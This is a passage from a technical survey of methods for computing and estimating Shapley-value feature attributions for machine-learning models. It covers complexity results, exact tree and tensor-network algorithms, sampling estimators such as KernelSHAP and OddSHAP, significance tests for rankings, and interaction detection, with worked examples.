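This proof needs very large weights. If the weights are small multiples of a common unit, a program can tabulate the distribution of their sum and find the average quickly. The hardness result also applies only to scores measured in probability. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so its marginal scores are easy to compute on that scale.

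Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, describe a broad class of logical models that are easy to explain when the features are independent. These models are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that are *decomposable*, meaning the inputs to an AND gate depend on different features, and *deterministic*, meaning no two inputs to an OR gate can be true together. The probability of an AND is then the product of its inputs' probabilities, and the probability of an OR is the sum. For example, "x₁ or x₂" is not deterministic, but it can be rewritten as "x₁, or else not x₁ and x₂", which is. If each feature is equally likely to be true or false, the probability is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

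Arenas and colleagues' algorithm works through the circuit from the inputs to the output. At each gate, it stores one sum for each coalition size. Decision trees are easy to rewrite as such circuits, and the circuits can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. Dropping either condition makes the problem #P-hard.

Approximating the scores can also be hard. Arenas and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm for formulas that are an OR of several ANDs can guarantee a small relative error or reliably tell which of two features has the higher score. Sampling can achieve a small absolute error, which is easier to guarantee.

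### The model, the value function and the data

When features are dependent, conditional averaging can make even trivial models hard to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one feature. Its conditional scores are NP-hard to compute if the data follow a naive Bayes distribution in which the other features depend on that one but are otherwise independent. If the distribution consists of the rows of a data set, the scores are #P-hard only because of the number of coalitions, since any single v(S) takes one pass through the rows. The marginal scores of the same model need almost no computation, because the returned feature gets its value minus its mean and every other feature gets zero.

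Marzouk and colleagues classified these problems by model, value function and distribution in their study of the many Shapley values. The table below gives their main results for explaining one prediction. "Co-NP-hard" means at least as hard as confirming that a problem of the kind described above has no solution. A dash marks a case they did not classify.

| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal, from a data set | Conditional, from a data set | Either average, independent features |
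|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or tree ensemble that adds scores | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Tree ensemble that votes on a class | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | – | NP-hard |
| Recurrent neural network with ReLU units | Co-NP-hard | Co-NP-hard | – | NP-hard |

For the entries marked only "hard", a polynomial-time algorithm would imply that P equals co-NP, which most experts consider very unlikely.

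Much of the practical appeal of marginal averaging comes from the first row. A marginal score over 100 rows is the average of 100 fixed-baseline scores, each easy to compute for a tree. A conditional average can't be split up this way, because it divides by the number of rows that match the instance on S, and that number changes with the coalition. The easy results for fixed baselines and marginal averages also extend to hidden Markov models, a family of distributions that allows dependence between features and includes independent features and data sets as special cases.

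Scores are easy to compute for an ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs because, by additivity, they are the sums of the trees' scores. This does not hold for an ensemble that takes a majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing scores is hard in that case by building an ensemble from a logical formula with m clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause gets one tree, which votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature equals 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so a majority of the 2m − 1 trees votes 1 only if every clause's tree does.

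Every feature is 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline, so the coalitions cover every assignment of values to the formula. The extra feature gets a positive score if and only if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. A user of a random forest can avoid the problem by explaining the average of the trees' class probabilities instead of the winning class.

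For neural networks, the proof uses weighted voting, in which a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. A sigmoid network can imitate such a vote, with each feature representing a voter. The network's exact scores could then be used to determine whether a particular voter can ever change the result, a problem for which no efficient algorithm is known. A simpler removal rule would not make the exact scores easier to compute, because with a fixed baseline each v(S) already takes only one run of the network.

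### Why trees are easy

A decision tree sends each input to one leaf and returns that leaf's value. With a fixed baseline, every input that the method creates is a mixture of the instance and the baseline. To reach a leaf, the mixture must pass all the tests on the path to it, and each feature on the path falls into one of four cases:

- If the instance's value and the baseline's both pass the feature's tests, the feature doesn't matter for this leaf.
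- If only the instance's value passes, the feature must be known.
- If only the baseline's value passes, the feature must be removed.
- If neither passes, no mixture can reach the leaf.

A leaf with value c therefore adds c to v(S) if S contains all of the r features that must be known and none of the l features that must be removed. Otherwise it adds nothing. The random-order form of the Shapley value then gives a closed formula. A feature that must be known switches the leaf on if it comes after the other r − 1 such features and before all l features that must be removed. Its score from this leaf is

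c · (r − 1)! l! / (r + l)!

A feature that must be removed switches the leaf off if it comes after all r of the required features and before the other l − 1 features that must be removed. Its score is

−c · r! (l − 1)! / (r + l)!

Suppose a tree estimates the chance that a bank approves a loan. If income is high, it returns 0.9. If income is low, it returns 0.6 for an applicant with a guarantor and 0.2 for one without. The instance has a high income and no guarantor, while the baseline has a low income and a guarantor.

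| Leaf | Value | Must be known | Must be removed | Score for income | Score for guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.9 | income | none | 0.9 | 0 |
| Low income, guarantor | 0.6 | none | income, guarantor | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Low income, no guarantor | 0.2 | guarantor | income | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The totals add up to 0.3, the instance's prediction of 0.9 minus the baseline's 0.6. The calculation never lists the coalitions, and features that don't appear on a path take no time. For marginal averaging, a program repeats the calculation for each background row and averages the results. For an ensemble, it adds up the results from each tree. With 500 trees of 64 leaves each and 100 background rows, this takes 3.2 million leaf calculations, regardless of the number of features. Direct enumeration with 30 features would take about 107 billion runs of the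 whole ensemble.

### Interactions from the same leaves

Thies and colleagues extend this argument to interaction indices. For a single leaf, a group has a non-zero interaction contribution only if it contains every feature that must be known and, beyond those, only features that must be removed. The contribution is c if the group contains an even number of features that must be removed, and −c if the number is odd.

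To score a group S, let q(t) be the weight that the index gives to the contribution of a group of t features containing S. For the Shapley interaction index, this is 1/(t − s + 1), where s is the size of S. Let u be the number of features in S that must be removed to reach the leaf. If all of S appears among the leaf's r + l features, the leaf contributes

c · Σ (−1)^(u + a) · C(l − u, a) · q(r + u + a), for a from 0 to l − u

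and otherwise it contributes nothing. Here a counts the other features that must be removed and that a larger group includes.

In the loan example, the high-income leaf contributes nothing to the pair's score because it doesn't depend on the guarantor. The second leaf contributes +0.6, since both features must be removed to reach it, and the third contributes −0.2, since only one must be, so the score is 0.4. The discrete derivative, 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.6, is also 0.4. The interaction is positive because having no guarantor lowers the prediction by 0.4 when income is low and has no effect when income is high.

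Scoring one group takes a single pass through the tree. Most groups need no calculation, because a group scores zero unless all its features appear together on some path. In a tree with at most six splits on any path, each leaf can affect at most 15 pairs, even if the data have thousands of features. An earlier method that used a Fourier transform to extract interactions could take time proportional to 4^d for a tree of depth d, or about a million steps at depth 10. Thies and colleagues developed their formula for trees that approximate other models, but it also gives exact interactions when the model itself is a tree ensemble.

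### TreeSHAP

*TreeSHAP*, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, made exact scores practical for large tree ensembles. One version computes marginal scores in the way just described. The original version, called *path-dependent*, needs no background rows. Instead, when it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

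Muschalik and colleagues explain why this is fast too. If all features are removed, a leaf contributes its value multiplied by the shares along its path. Making a feature known removes its shares from the product if the instance passes that feature's tests on the path, and otherwise sets the product to zero. Each leaf's contribution to v(S) is therefore a product with one factor per known feature.

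Suppose a leaf has value 1, its path has shares 1/2 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂, and the instance passes both tests. The leaf contributes 1/6 to v(∅). Knowing x₁ doubles this contribution, and knowing x₂ triples it. The polynomial (2 + y)(3 + y) = 6 + 5y + y² groups the coalitions by size. Multiplying its coefficients by 1/6 gives the leaf's contributions, which are 1 when both features are known, 5/6 in total for the two single-feature coalitions, and 1/6 when neither is known. A later version, *Linear TreeSHAP*, stores such polynomials and computes all the scores in one pass through the tree. Muschalik and colleagues' algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, adds further polynomials to obtain Shapley interactions of any order.

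The creators of TreeSHAP described the path-dependent rule as a conditional average, but Van den Broeck and colleagues show that this is wrong with a data set of six rows: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. Take a model that returns 1 if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and explain its output for (1, 0). A tree can compute this function by testing either feature first:

| Rule | v({1}) | v({2}) | Scores |
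|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ tested first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Path-dependent, x₂ tested first | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/12, 5/12 |
| Conditional | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/12, 5/12 |

Both trees give the same output for every input, but the order of their tests determines which feature gets more credit. The path-dependent rule uses the right share for the feature tested second but doesn't account for the information that feature gives about the first. Path-dependent scores therefore depend on how a tree is arranged as well as on the function it computes. Computing exact conditional scores is #P-hard, so under the usual complexity assumptions, no refinement of TreeSHAP could do it in polynomial time.

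### Other models with useful structure

Some other models besides trees also make the sum over coalitions manageable. Witter and colleagues mention exact methods for Gaussian processes, some kernel methods and graph neural networks, among others. A more general approach uses *tensor networks*, which represent a huge table of numbers as a combination of small tables. The simplest kind, a *tensor train*, has one small table per feature, linked in a chain. To look up an entry of the huge table, a program picks one matrix from each small table and multiplies them.

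*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for marginal scores when both the model and the data distribution are tensor networks. The Shapley weights form a tensor train of moderate size, and combining this train with a table of coalition values produces the scores without listing the coalitions. For tensor trains, this takes polynomial time. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The result also covers linear models, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees, because these can be converted to tensor trains.

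The same paper covers what makes exact scores hard to compute for neural networks, using *binarized* networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. The scores remain hard to compute even if the number of layers is limited to a constant. If the width of the layers is fixed instead, they can be computed in polynomial time. A deep, narrow network may therefore be easier to explain exactly than a shallow, wide one, though this has been proved only for binarized networks.

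A tensor network can also approximate a model that has no such structure. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, explain predictions about graphs, such as molecules, whose atoms serve as the features. They run the model on a sample of coalitions and fit a tensor network with the same connections as the graph. For each atom, they calculate how much knowing it changes the fitted network's average output when every other atom is known with probability t. The results for several values of t determine a polynomial, much as in Van den Broeck and colleagues' proof, and its average between t = 0 and t = 1 is the atom's Shapley value.

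On small molecules, the scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones with as few as 50 runs of the model. A similarity of 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional. But the calculation is exact only for the fitted network, so any error in the fit carries over to the scores. The method also assumes that interactions are mostly local, so long-range interactions may require a much larger network.

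For causal scores, Witter and colleagues use the structure of the causal graph to group together coalitions that must have the same value because some of their interventions are redundant. Each group contains every coalition between a smallest set and a largest one, and a short formula gives the group's total weight in each Shapley value. Their algorithm starts from the full set of features and finds every group by removing features one at a time, so its running time is proportional to the number of groups.

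The number of groups depends on the graph. If 30 features form a single causal chain that leads to the outcome, only the coalition's last feature in the chain matters, so there are 31 groups, including the one for the empty coalition. If all 30 influence the outcome directly and don't influence one another, every coalition is its own group and the algorithm saves no computation. In graphs learned from real data sets, the number of groups usually fell between these extremes.

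### Provable bounds for neural networks

Ordinary neural networks have no structure that makes exact scores easy to compute in general, but a particular network may behave simply near a particular instance. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with techniques developed to prove that a network's output stays within safe limits.

To score feature i, their algorithm starts with all the coalitions that lack i in one group. It calculates a lower and an upper limit on i's effect that hold for every coalition in the group, which also gives limits on the score. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the group in two according to whether some other feature is known, and calculates new limits for each half. After several splits, a group has some features that are always known and others that are always removed. If the total number of these features is s and k of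 them are known, the group's share of the Shapley weight is

k! (s − k)! / (s + 1)!

Multiplying each group's limits by its share and adding the results gives guaranteed limits on the score. In the OR example, the first input's effect is 1/4 if the second is removed and 0 if it is known, so the score must be between 0 and 1/4. One split separates the two cases, each with a share of 1/2, and gives the exact score of 1/8. The algorithm stops splitting a group when its lower and upper limits are equal, which happens immediately for a linear model. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their limits can also become equal well before every coalition has its own group.

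Boetius and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on tabular data, using marginal averages over 100 background rows and a time limit of 600 seconds. For up to 20 features, listing all the coalitions with the shap library was faster. On one data set it took 9 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the new method. With more features, listing ran out of GPU memory, while the new method found exact scores for up to 25 features, with a median time of 316 seconds for the largest case. For 30 features, it found each score to within 1% of the network's output in 322 seconds. For 60 features, it reached 10% in 13 seconds but did not reach 1% within the time limit.

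A margin of 10% of the output can be larger than most individual scores, so scores computed to within that margin may identify the main features but not the signs of the others. The time depends on more than the number of features. The method found exact scores for 64 blocks of pixels in a handwritten digit in 34 seconds because many coalitions gave the same output, but it could not find tight limits for three tabular data sets with fewer than 60 features. On another data set, replacing the network's ReLU units with smooth tanh units increased the time for exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds. In the worst case, the method has to examine every coalition.

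## Estimating single-feature scores from sampled subsets

When a model has no structure that an exact algorithm can use, a program can still estimate its Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions. The estimates have a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

### The 2010 algorithm

A Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the features, and under most removal rules each v(S) is an average too, over the values that could replace the missing ones. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled from both averages at once. To estimate the score of feature i for an instance x, their algorithm repeats these steps m times:

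1. Draw a random ordering of the features.
2. Draw a random background instance y.
3. Build an input with x's values for feature i and every feature before it in the ordering, and y's values for the rest.
4. Build a second input that is the same except that feature i also has y's value.
5. Run the classifier on both inputs and record the first output minus the second.

The estimate is the mean of the m differences. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be exactly right on average over many repetitions. The algorithm never computes any v(S), so it also works for continuous features, which have infinitely many replacement values. In the 2010 version, every combination of values is equally likely to be drawn as y. Drawing y from the rows of a data set gives marginal scores instead.

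In the OR example at (1, 1), the recorded difference for the first input is 1 if that input comes first in the ordering and y is (0, 0), and 0 otherwise. The expected difference is therefore 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8, which is the Shapley value.

### How many samples are enough

Let σ² be the variance of a single recorded difference. The mean of m independent differences has variance σ²/m and, by the central limit theorem, roughly follows a normal distribution. To keep the error below e with a chosen level of confidence, the algorithm needs

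m = z²σ²/e²

samples, where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. If the model's output is a probability, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if half of the differences are +1 and half are −1. In this worst case, an error below 0.01 takes about 66,000 samples per feature, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko give as approximately 65,000.

The number of features, n, does not appear in the formula, so each score needs the same number of samples however many features there are. Doubling n doubles the total work because there are twice as many scores to estimate. With 60 features, the worst case is about 8 million runs of the model, while there are more than 10¹⁸ coalitions. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples. The 99% confidence level applies to each score separately, so about one score in a hundred will be off by more than the margin.

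Most models need fewer samples than the worst case. In the OR example, σ² is 7/64, so about 7,300 samples are enough. For a relevant feature in the parity problem, σ² is 17/36, so about 31,000 samples are needed.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the algorithm on 23 data sets with eight types of model. The synthetic data sets had few enough features to calculate the scores exactly. On these, about 1,000 samples per feature usually gave a fairly small error, and more than 10,000 gave estimates very close to the exact scores. The largest variance for any feature value was 0.44, which implies a 99% margin of error of about 0.05 after 1,000 samples. Models that had learned little needed few samples because their output hardly changed.

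On a laptop of the time, most explanations with an error below 0.01 took less than a minute. Boosted naive Bayes models on a few data sets, and a neural network on mushroom data, took longer because their predictions were slow. The slowest case was the Arrhythmia data set, with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. The variances there were so small that, by the formula above, about 19,000 samples would have been enough for all 279 features together. Slow predictions therefore probably account for much of that hour.

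### Using an evaluation for more than one feature

The 2010 algorithm runs the model twice for each difference and then discards both outputs. *Permutation sampling* reuses outputs across differences. It starts from the background instance and changes the features to x's values one at a time, in a random order. This gives one difference for every feature in n + 1 runs, where the 2010 algorithm would need 2n.

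Each output still contributes to at most two scores, those of the feature just changed and the next one. *Maximum sample reuse* (MSR) uses every sampled coalition for every feature. It estimates feature i's score as a weighted average of v over the sampled coalitions that contain i, minus a weighted average over those that do not.

The disadvantage of MSR is that its estimates are noisy. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) explain in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that the variance of MSR depends on the size of v(S) itself, while the variance of the earlier methods depends only on the differences between neighbouring coalitions. For example, if v is 0.9 for every coalition, permutation sampling gives the correct score of zero from the first ordering, but MSR subtracts one noisy average of large values from another and generally gives a nonzero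 score.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee found a better way to reuse samples in 2017. They started from LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME's weights for those copies were a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights makes the coefficients of a linear fit equal the Shapley values. (Game theorists had proved the underlying result in 1988.) The scores are the numbers φ₁, …, φₙ that minimise

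Σ w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φᵢ over i in S]², over all S except ∅ and N

while adding up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are the same as in Faith-Shap:

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where s is the size of S. For OR at (1, 1), only the two single-feature coalitions enter the sum, and each has v(S) − v(∅) = 1/4. The two scores must add up to 1/4, so the best fit is 1/8 each.

The weight w(S) is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match them exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes treating these two requirements as constraints. Some programs instead use a very large weight, such as the 10⁶ mentioned in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024).

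Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest have the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014. A coalition of one feature shows that feature's effect alone, and a coalition of nine shows the effect of removing the tenth. There are only ten of each, compared with 252 coalitions of five. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a coalition has more influence on the scores when there are few others of its size.

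KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights and solves the regression on the sample. If v is additive, the answer is exact once the sample determines all n coefficients. Otherwise, the error depends on how far v is from additive. The estimates are slightly biased. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) introduced an unbiased version, but it was less accurate than the original.

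The constraint also means that KernelSHAP's scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), however few coalitions it samples. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

### Choosing which coalitions to sample

Sampling in proportion to the weights was a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced it with a standard tool from regression. The *leverage score* of a data point measures how much it can influence the fit because of its position, whatever value is observed there. Computing leverage scores for 2ⁿ coalitions would normally be impossible, but Musco and Witter proved that a coalition of size s has a leverage score of exactly 1/C(n, s). Their method, LeverageSHAP, therefore only has to pick a size from 1 to n − 1, each equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. For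 ten features, the two methods distribute their samples as follows:

| Coalition size | 1 or 9 | 2 or 8 | 3 or 7 | 4 or 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one coalition in the regression | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 |
| Share of KernelSHAP's samples | 39% | 22% | 17% | 15% | 7% |
| Share of LeverageSHAP's samples | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 11% |

LeverageSHAP reweights the sampled coalitions to correct for the change, so it estimates the same scores. Musco and Witter proved that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, sampling a number of coalitions proportional to n log n gives a fit almost as good as the best additive one. The scores still have larger errors when v is far from additive.

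LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the shap library's KernelSHAP on eight data sets. The models were tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP gave the exact scores. On census data, with ten coalitions per feature, its squared error was 0.4% of the squared size of the true scores, compared with 1.0% for the library's KernelSHAP and 6.0% for KernelSHAP without the library's refinements.

Two refinements matter more than the choice of sampling probabilities. One is to avoid drawing the same subset twice, which helps mainly when there are few features. The other is *paired sampling*, in which the program evaluates each subset it draws along with its complement, the subset of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's experiments with different sample sizes, pairing reduced LeverageSHAP's error by a factor of about four or more.

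All these methods fix their sampling probabilities in advance. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses Bayesian experimental design to choose coalitions based on earlier results.

### Why pairing works

Researchers used paired sampling for years without a general explanation of its success. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supplied one by splitting v into two parts:

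odd part: [v(S) − v(N \ S)] / 2

even part: [v(S) + v(N \ S)] / 2

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so its Shapley values are all zero. If feature i joins a set P in one ordering, then in the reversed ordering it joins the features that used to come after it. The coalitions before and after it joins are now the complements of P ∪ {i} and P, so the even part changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, and the two changes cancel. By additivity, the Shapley values of v are therefore those of its odd part.

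In the OR example, the odd part is −1/8 for the empty coalition, 0 for each single input and 1/8 for both. Each input adds 1/8, so an additive formula fits the odd part exactly, even though OR is not additive. An additive formula also fits the odd part of any v whose interactions involve at most two features.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that sampling in pairs splits the regression into separate fits for the even and odd parts, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the scores. *Adalina* (2026) shows that, for a different estimator, pairing amounts to using half the difference between v(S) and the value of the complement of S.

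### Fitting more than an additive formula

KernelSHAP approximates v by an additive formula and returns that formula's Shapley values. A more flexible formula can fit v more closely, but its Shapley values must also be easy to compute.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for groups of features to the regression. Each feature's score is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to. The estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows to cover all coalitions, whichever groups the user includes.

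The PolySHAP paper also shows that, with paired samples, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as PolySHAP with all pairs of features included, so adding terms helps only when they cover groups of three or more features. In tests on 15 value functions, those terms made the estimates more accurate when there were few features. With 60 features there are 34,220 groups of three, more than the largest sample of 20,000 coalitions could support, so PolySHAP could include only some of them and the gains were modest.

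*RegressionMSR*, the method that Witter, Liu and Musco proposed, uses a tree ensemble as the formula. It fits a function g to the sampled values of v and relies on additivity:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

An exact tree algorithm computes the first term, and MSR estimates the second. MSR's noise now depends on the size of v − g, which is small if the fit is good. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides the coalitions into ten parts, fits g on nine, uses the tenth to correct it, and averages the results over the ten choices of held-out part. Thies and colleagues confirmed on 32 data sets that the correction reliably improves estimates for single features.

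With 40 coalitions per feature, RegressionMSR's average squared error over eight data sets was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. With very small samples the trees fit poorly, and KernelSHAP does better. For the larger data sets, the models being explained were random forests, which favors a method that fits trees.

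*OddSHAP*, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on their result about odd parts, avoids most of PolySHAP's extra terms. It uses a different kind of term for each group T, equal to 1 if an even number of T's features are known and −1 if an odd number are. Such a term is odd exactly when T has an odd number of features, so OddSHAP can ignore every group of two, four or six. It works in three steps:

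1. Sample coalitions in pairs.
2. Fit a tree ensemble to their values and use it to find the odd-sized groups with the largest coefficients.
3. Fit a regression with only those groups and the single features.

If β_T is the coefficient of T in the final regression, feature i's score is −2 · Σ β_T/|T|, where the sum is over all odd-sized T that contain i. In the OR example, each input has a coefficient of −1/16, so its score is again 1/8.

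Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on eight value functions. The table gives some of their results with about 100 coalitions per feature, as mean squared errors in units of 0.00001:

| Estimator | Text classifier, 14 words | Cancer data, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 75 | 2,200 | 4,700 |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 11 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.2 | 62 |
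| PolySHAP with groups of three | 8.0 | 4.0 | – |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

In a separate test with 10,000 coalitions and one regression term for every ten coalitions, OddSHAP's error was at least 6 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, which is OddSHAP without the interaction terms. On the cancer data, it was 62 times lower. Adding too many terms caused overfitting and made the estimates worse again.

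OddSHAP is not always the best choice. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it returns the scores of the fitted trees. Its regression time grows with the cube of the sample size, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of terms when samples are large. A competing method that assumes no interactions among five or more features was more accurate on most of the tree models, but much less accurate on the text and image networks, where such interactions occur.

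These comparisons count evaluations of v, each of which can take many runs of the model. With marginal averaging over 100 background rows, one evaluation takes 100 runs. The 2010 algorithm uses two runs per sample and draws a new background instance each time, so its margin of error also includes the variation from the choice of background. An estimator that always uses the same 100 rows can match the exact scores for those rows and still differ from the scores for another 100.

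### Sampling error in rankings

Users often care more about which features come first than about the exact scores. A ranking can change even when every score is nearly right, because two scores may be closer together than their margins of error. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples each of two features needs for a statistical test to separate them:

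m = z² (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (φᵢ − φⱼ)²

At the 5% level, z is 1.96. If both variances are 0.1, separating scores of 0.10 and 0.08 takes about 1,900 samples per feature. Separating 0.10 from 0.098 takes about 190,000.

An ordinary test between the top two features is flawed because the user picks the leader after seeing the scores, and a feature may lead partly through luck. Goldwasser and Hooker's test, which accounts for this selection, compares the leader with every feature below it and verifies first place only if all the comparisons are significant. It then does the same for second place and so on, stopping at the first failure. A variant checks only whether the right features are in the top five, in any order.

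They applied the test to neural networks on five data sets, explaining 30 inputs from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. For more than a quarter of the inputs from the German Credit data, which have 20 features, the test could not verify even the top feature at a permitted error rate of 5%. The median number of verified ranks was one at that rate and two at 20%. Where the test failed, the sample was too small to exclude the alternatives, but the top feature may still have been correct.

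A user who gets an uncertain ranking and keeps sampling until the test succeeds raises the error rate, since every extra test is another chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. *SPRT-SHAP* uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the user repeats it. *StableSHAP* discards the samples for the two features it could not separate and draws a new, larger set for them. StableSHAP needs few samples when the ranking is clear. For one person in the census data, marital status led by so much that the initial 100 samples were enough, and most of the further sampling went to features whose ranks were in doubt. When the methods reached a result, their error rates stayed within the chosen limits. At the 10% level, each of the five data sets had at least one input for which SPRT-SHAP could not settle the order of the top five features.

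A report of sampled scores should give the number of coalitions, the background data and a standard error for each score. If it ranks the features, it should mark which ranks passed a test and present the others as tied. Suppose income is clearly first and the next three features are too close to separate. The report could then list "income, followed by age, debt and occupation in uncertain order", because numbering them from one to four would suggest an order that another run could easily reverse.

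## Finding interactions among many features

A prompt of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Hiding one group and leaving every other word in place takes one model call. At a hundredth of a second per call, testing all the pairs this way takes 83 minutes and testing all the triples takes 19 days, and each group is tested in only one context.

The search can be faster if most groups don't matter. A value function is *sparse* if few of its interactions are large, and it has low order if the large ones involve few features. The prompt has about 8 trillion groups of up to five words, but 43 yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them, because 2⁴³ is almost 9 trillion. If only 100 groups matter, about 4,300 well-chosen answers could identify them all.

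Language models seem to meet this condition fairly often. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which examines how fine-tuning changes a language model's interactions, found that only a small fraction of the interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero.

### Methods that score every group

The simplest estimator of the Shapley interaction index puts the features in random order, as permutation sampling does for single features. An ordering gives information about a pair of features only if the two are adjacent, so with 1,000 features, each ordering updates one pair in 500.

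Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, showed how to use every model call for every group. An interaction index is a weighted average of discrete derivatives, and each coalition T appears in exactly one discrete derivative of a group S, the one whose context is T without the members of S. The score of S is therefore a single sum over all coalitions:

Σ (−1)^(s − k) · w(t − k) · [v(T) − v(∅)], over all T

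Here s and t are the sizes of S and T, k is the number of features they share, and w is the weight that the index gives to a context of that size. The outputs v(T) don't depend on S, so a program can sample coalitions once and reweight the same outputs for each group. SHAP-IQ evaluates all of the smallest and largest coalitions where the budget allows, and samples the rest.

The estimates are unbiased but noisy. Thies and colleagues show that if all coalition sizes are equally likely, the variance for a group of s ≥ 2 features out of n can grow in proportion to n^(s−1)/m, where m is the number of sampled coalitions. For a triple among 1,000 features, n^(s−1) is a million. As with MSR for single features, the variance also depends on the size of the outputs themselves.

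Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words and 50 images divided into 14 regions. It estimated Shapley interactions more accurately than permutation sampling did. But when they charted the scores of all groups of up to four features, the chart was more accurate if they left out the sampled coalitions and used only the exhaustively evaluated ones. With 14 features there are only 16,384 coalitions, which was also the largest budget in the test.

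Regression reduces the noise. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) extends KernelSHAP by proving that the Shapley interaction indices of pairs also solve a weighted least-squares problem. For larger groups, this is a conjecture supported by numerical checks. The paper's order-2 approximation of v is v(∅) plus the Shapley values of the known features, minus half the sum of the interaction indices of all pairs with one known and one hidden feature.

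For OR at (1, 1), each input has a Shapley value of 1/8 and the pair has an interaction index of −1/4. When only the first input is known, the additive part predicts a rise of 1/8 and the split pair adds another 1/8, which gives the correct total of 1/4.

Interactions are harder to find among many features because there are more scores to estimate. With 30 features, an order-2 explanation has 465 scores, which can be estimated well from a few thousand coalitions. With 1,000 features it has 500,500, so an ordinary regression needs at least that many coalitions. Both methods also score every group, including the vast majority that have almost no effect.

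### The Fourier representation

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the few large interactions without listing the rest. They describe v in a different basis from the interaction contributions used so far, which form the *AND basis*: I(T) counts towards v(S) only if all the features in T are known. In the *Fourier* or *parity* basis, every group counts towards every coalition, but with a sign:

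v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, over all T

As in OddSHAP, the sign is positive if S contains an even number of T's features and negative if it contains an odd number. (This parity concerns how many features are known, not their values, so it has nothing to do with the parity problem of the earlier sections.) The coefficients are signed averages of all the outputs:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ v(S) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|, over all S

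For OR at (1, 1), v is 3/4 when nothing is known and 1 otherwise. The table gives the sign of each group's term for each coalition.

| Known features | v | Sign for ∅ | Sign for {1} | Sign for {2} | Sign for {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | + | + | + | + |
| 1 | 1 | + | − | + | − |
| 2 | 1 | + | + | − | − |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | + | − | − | + |
| Coefficient F | | 15/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |

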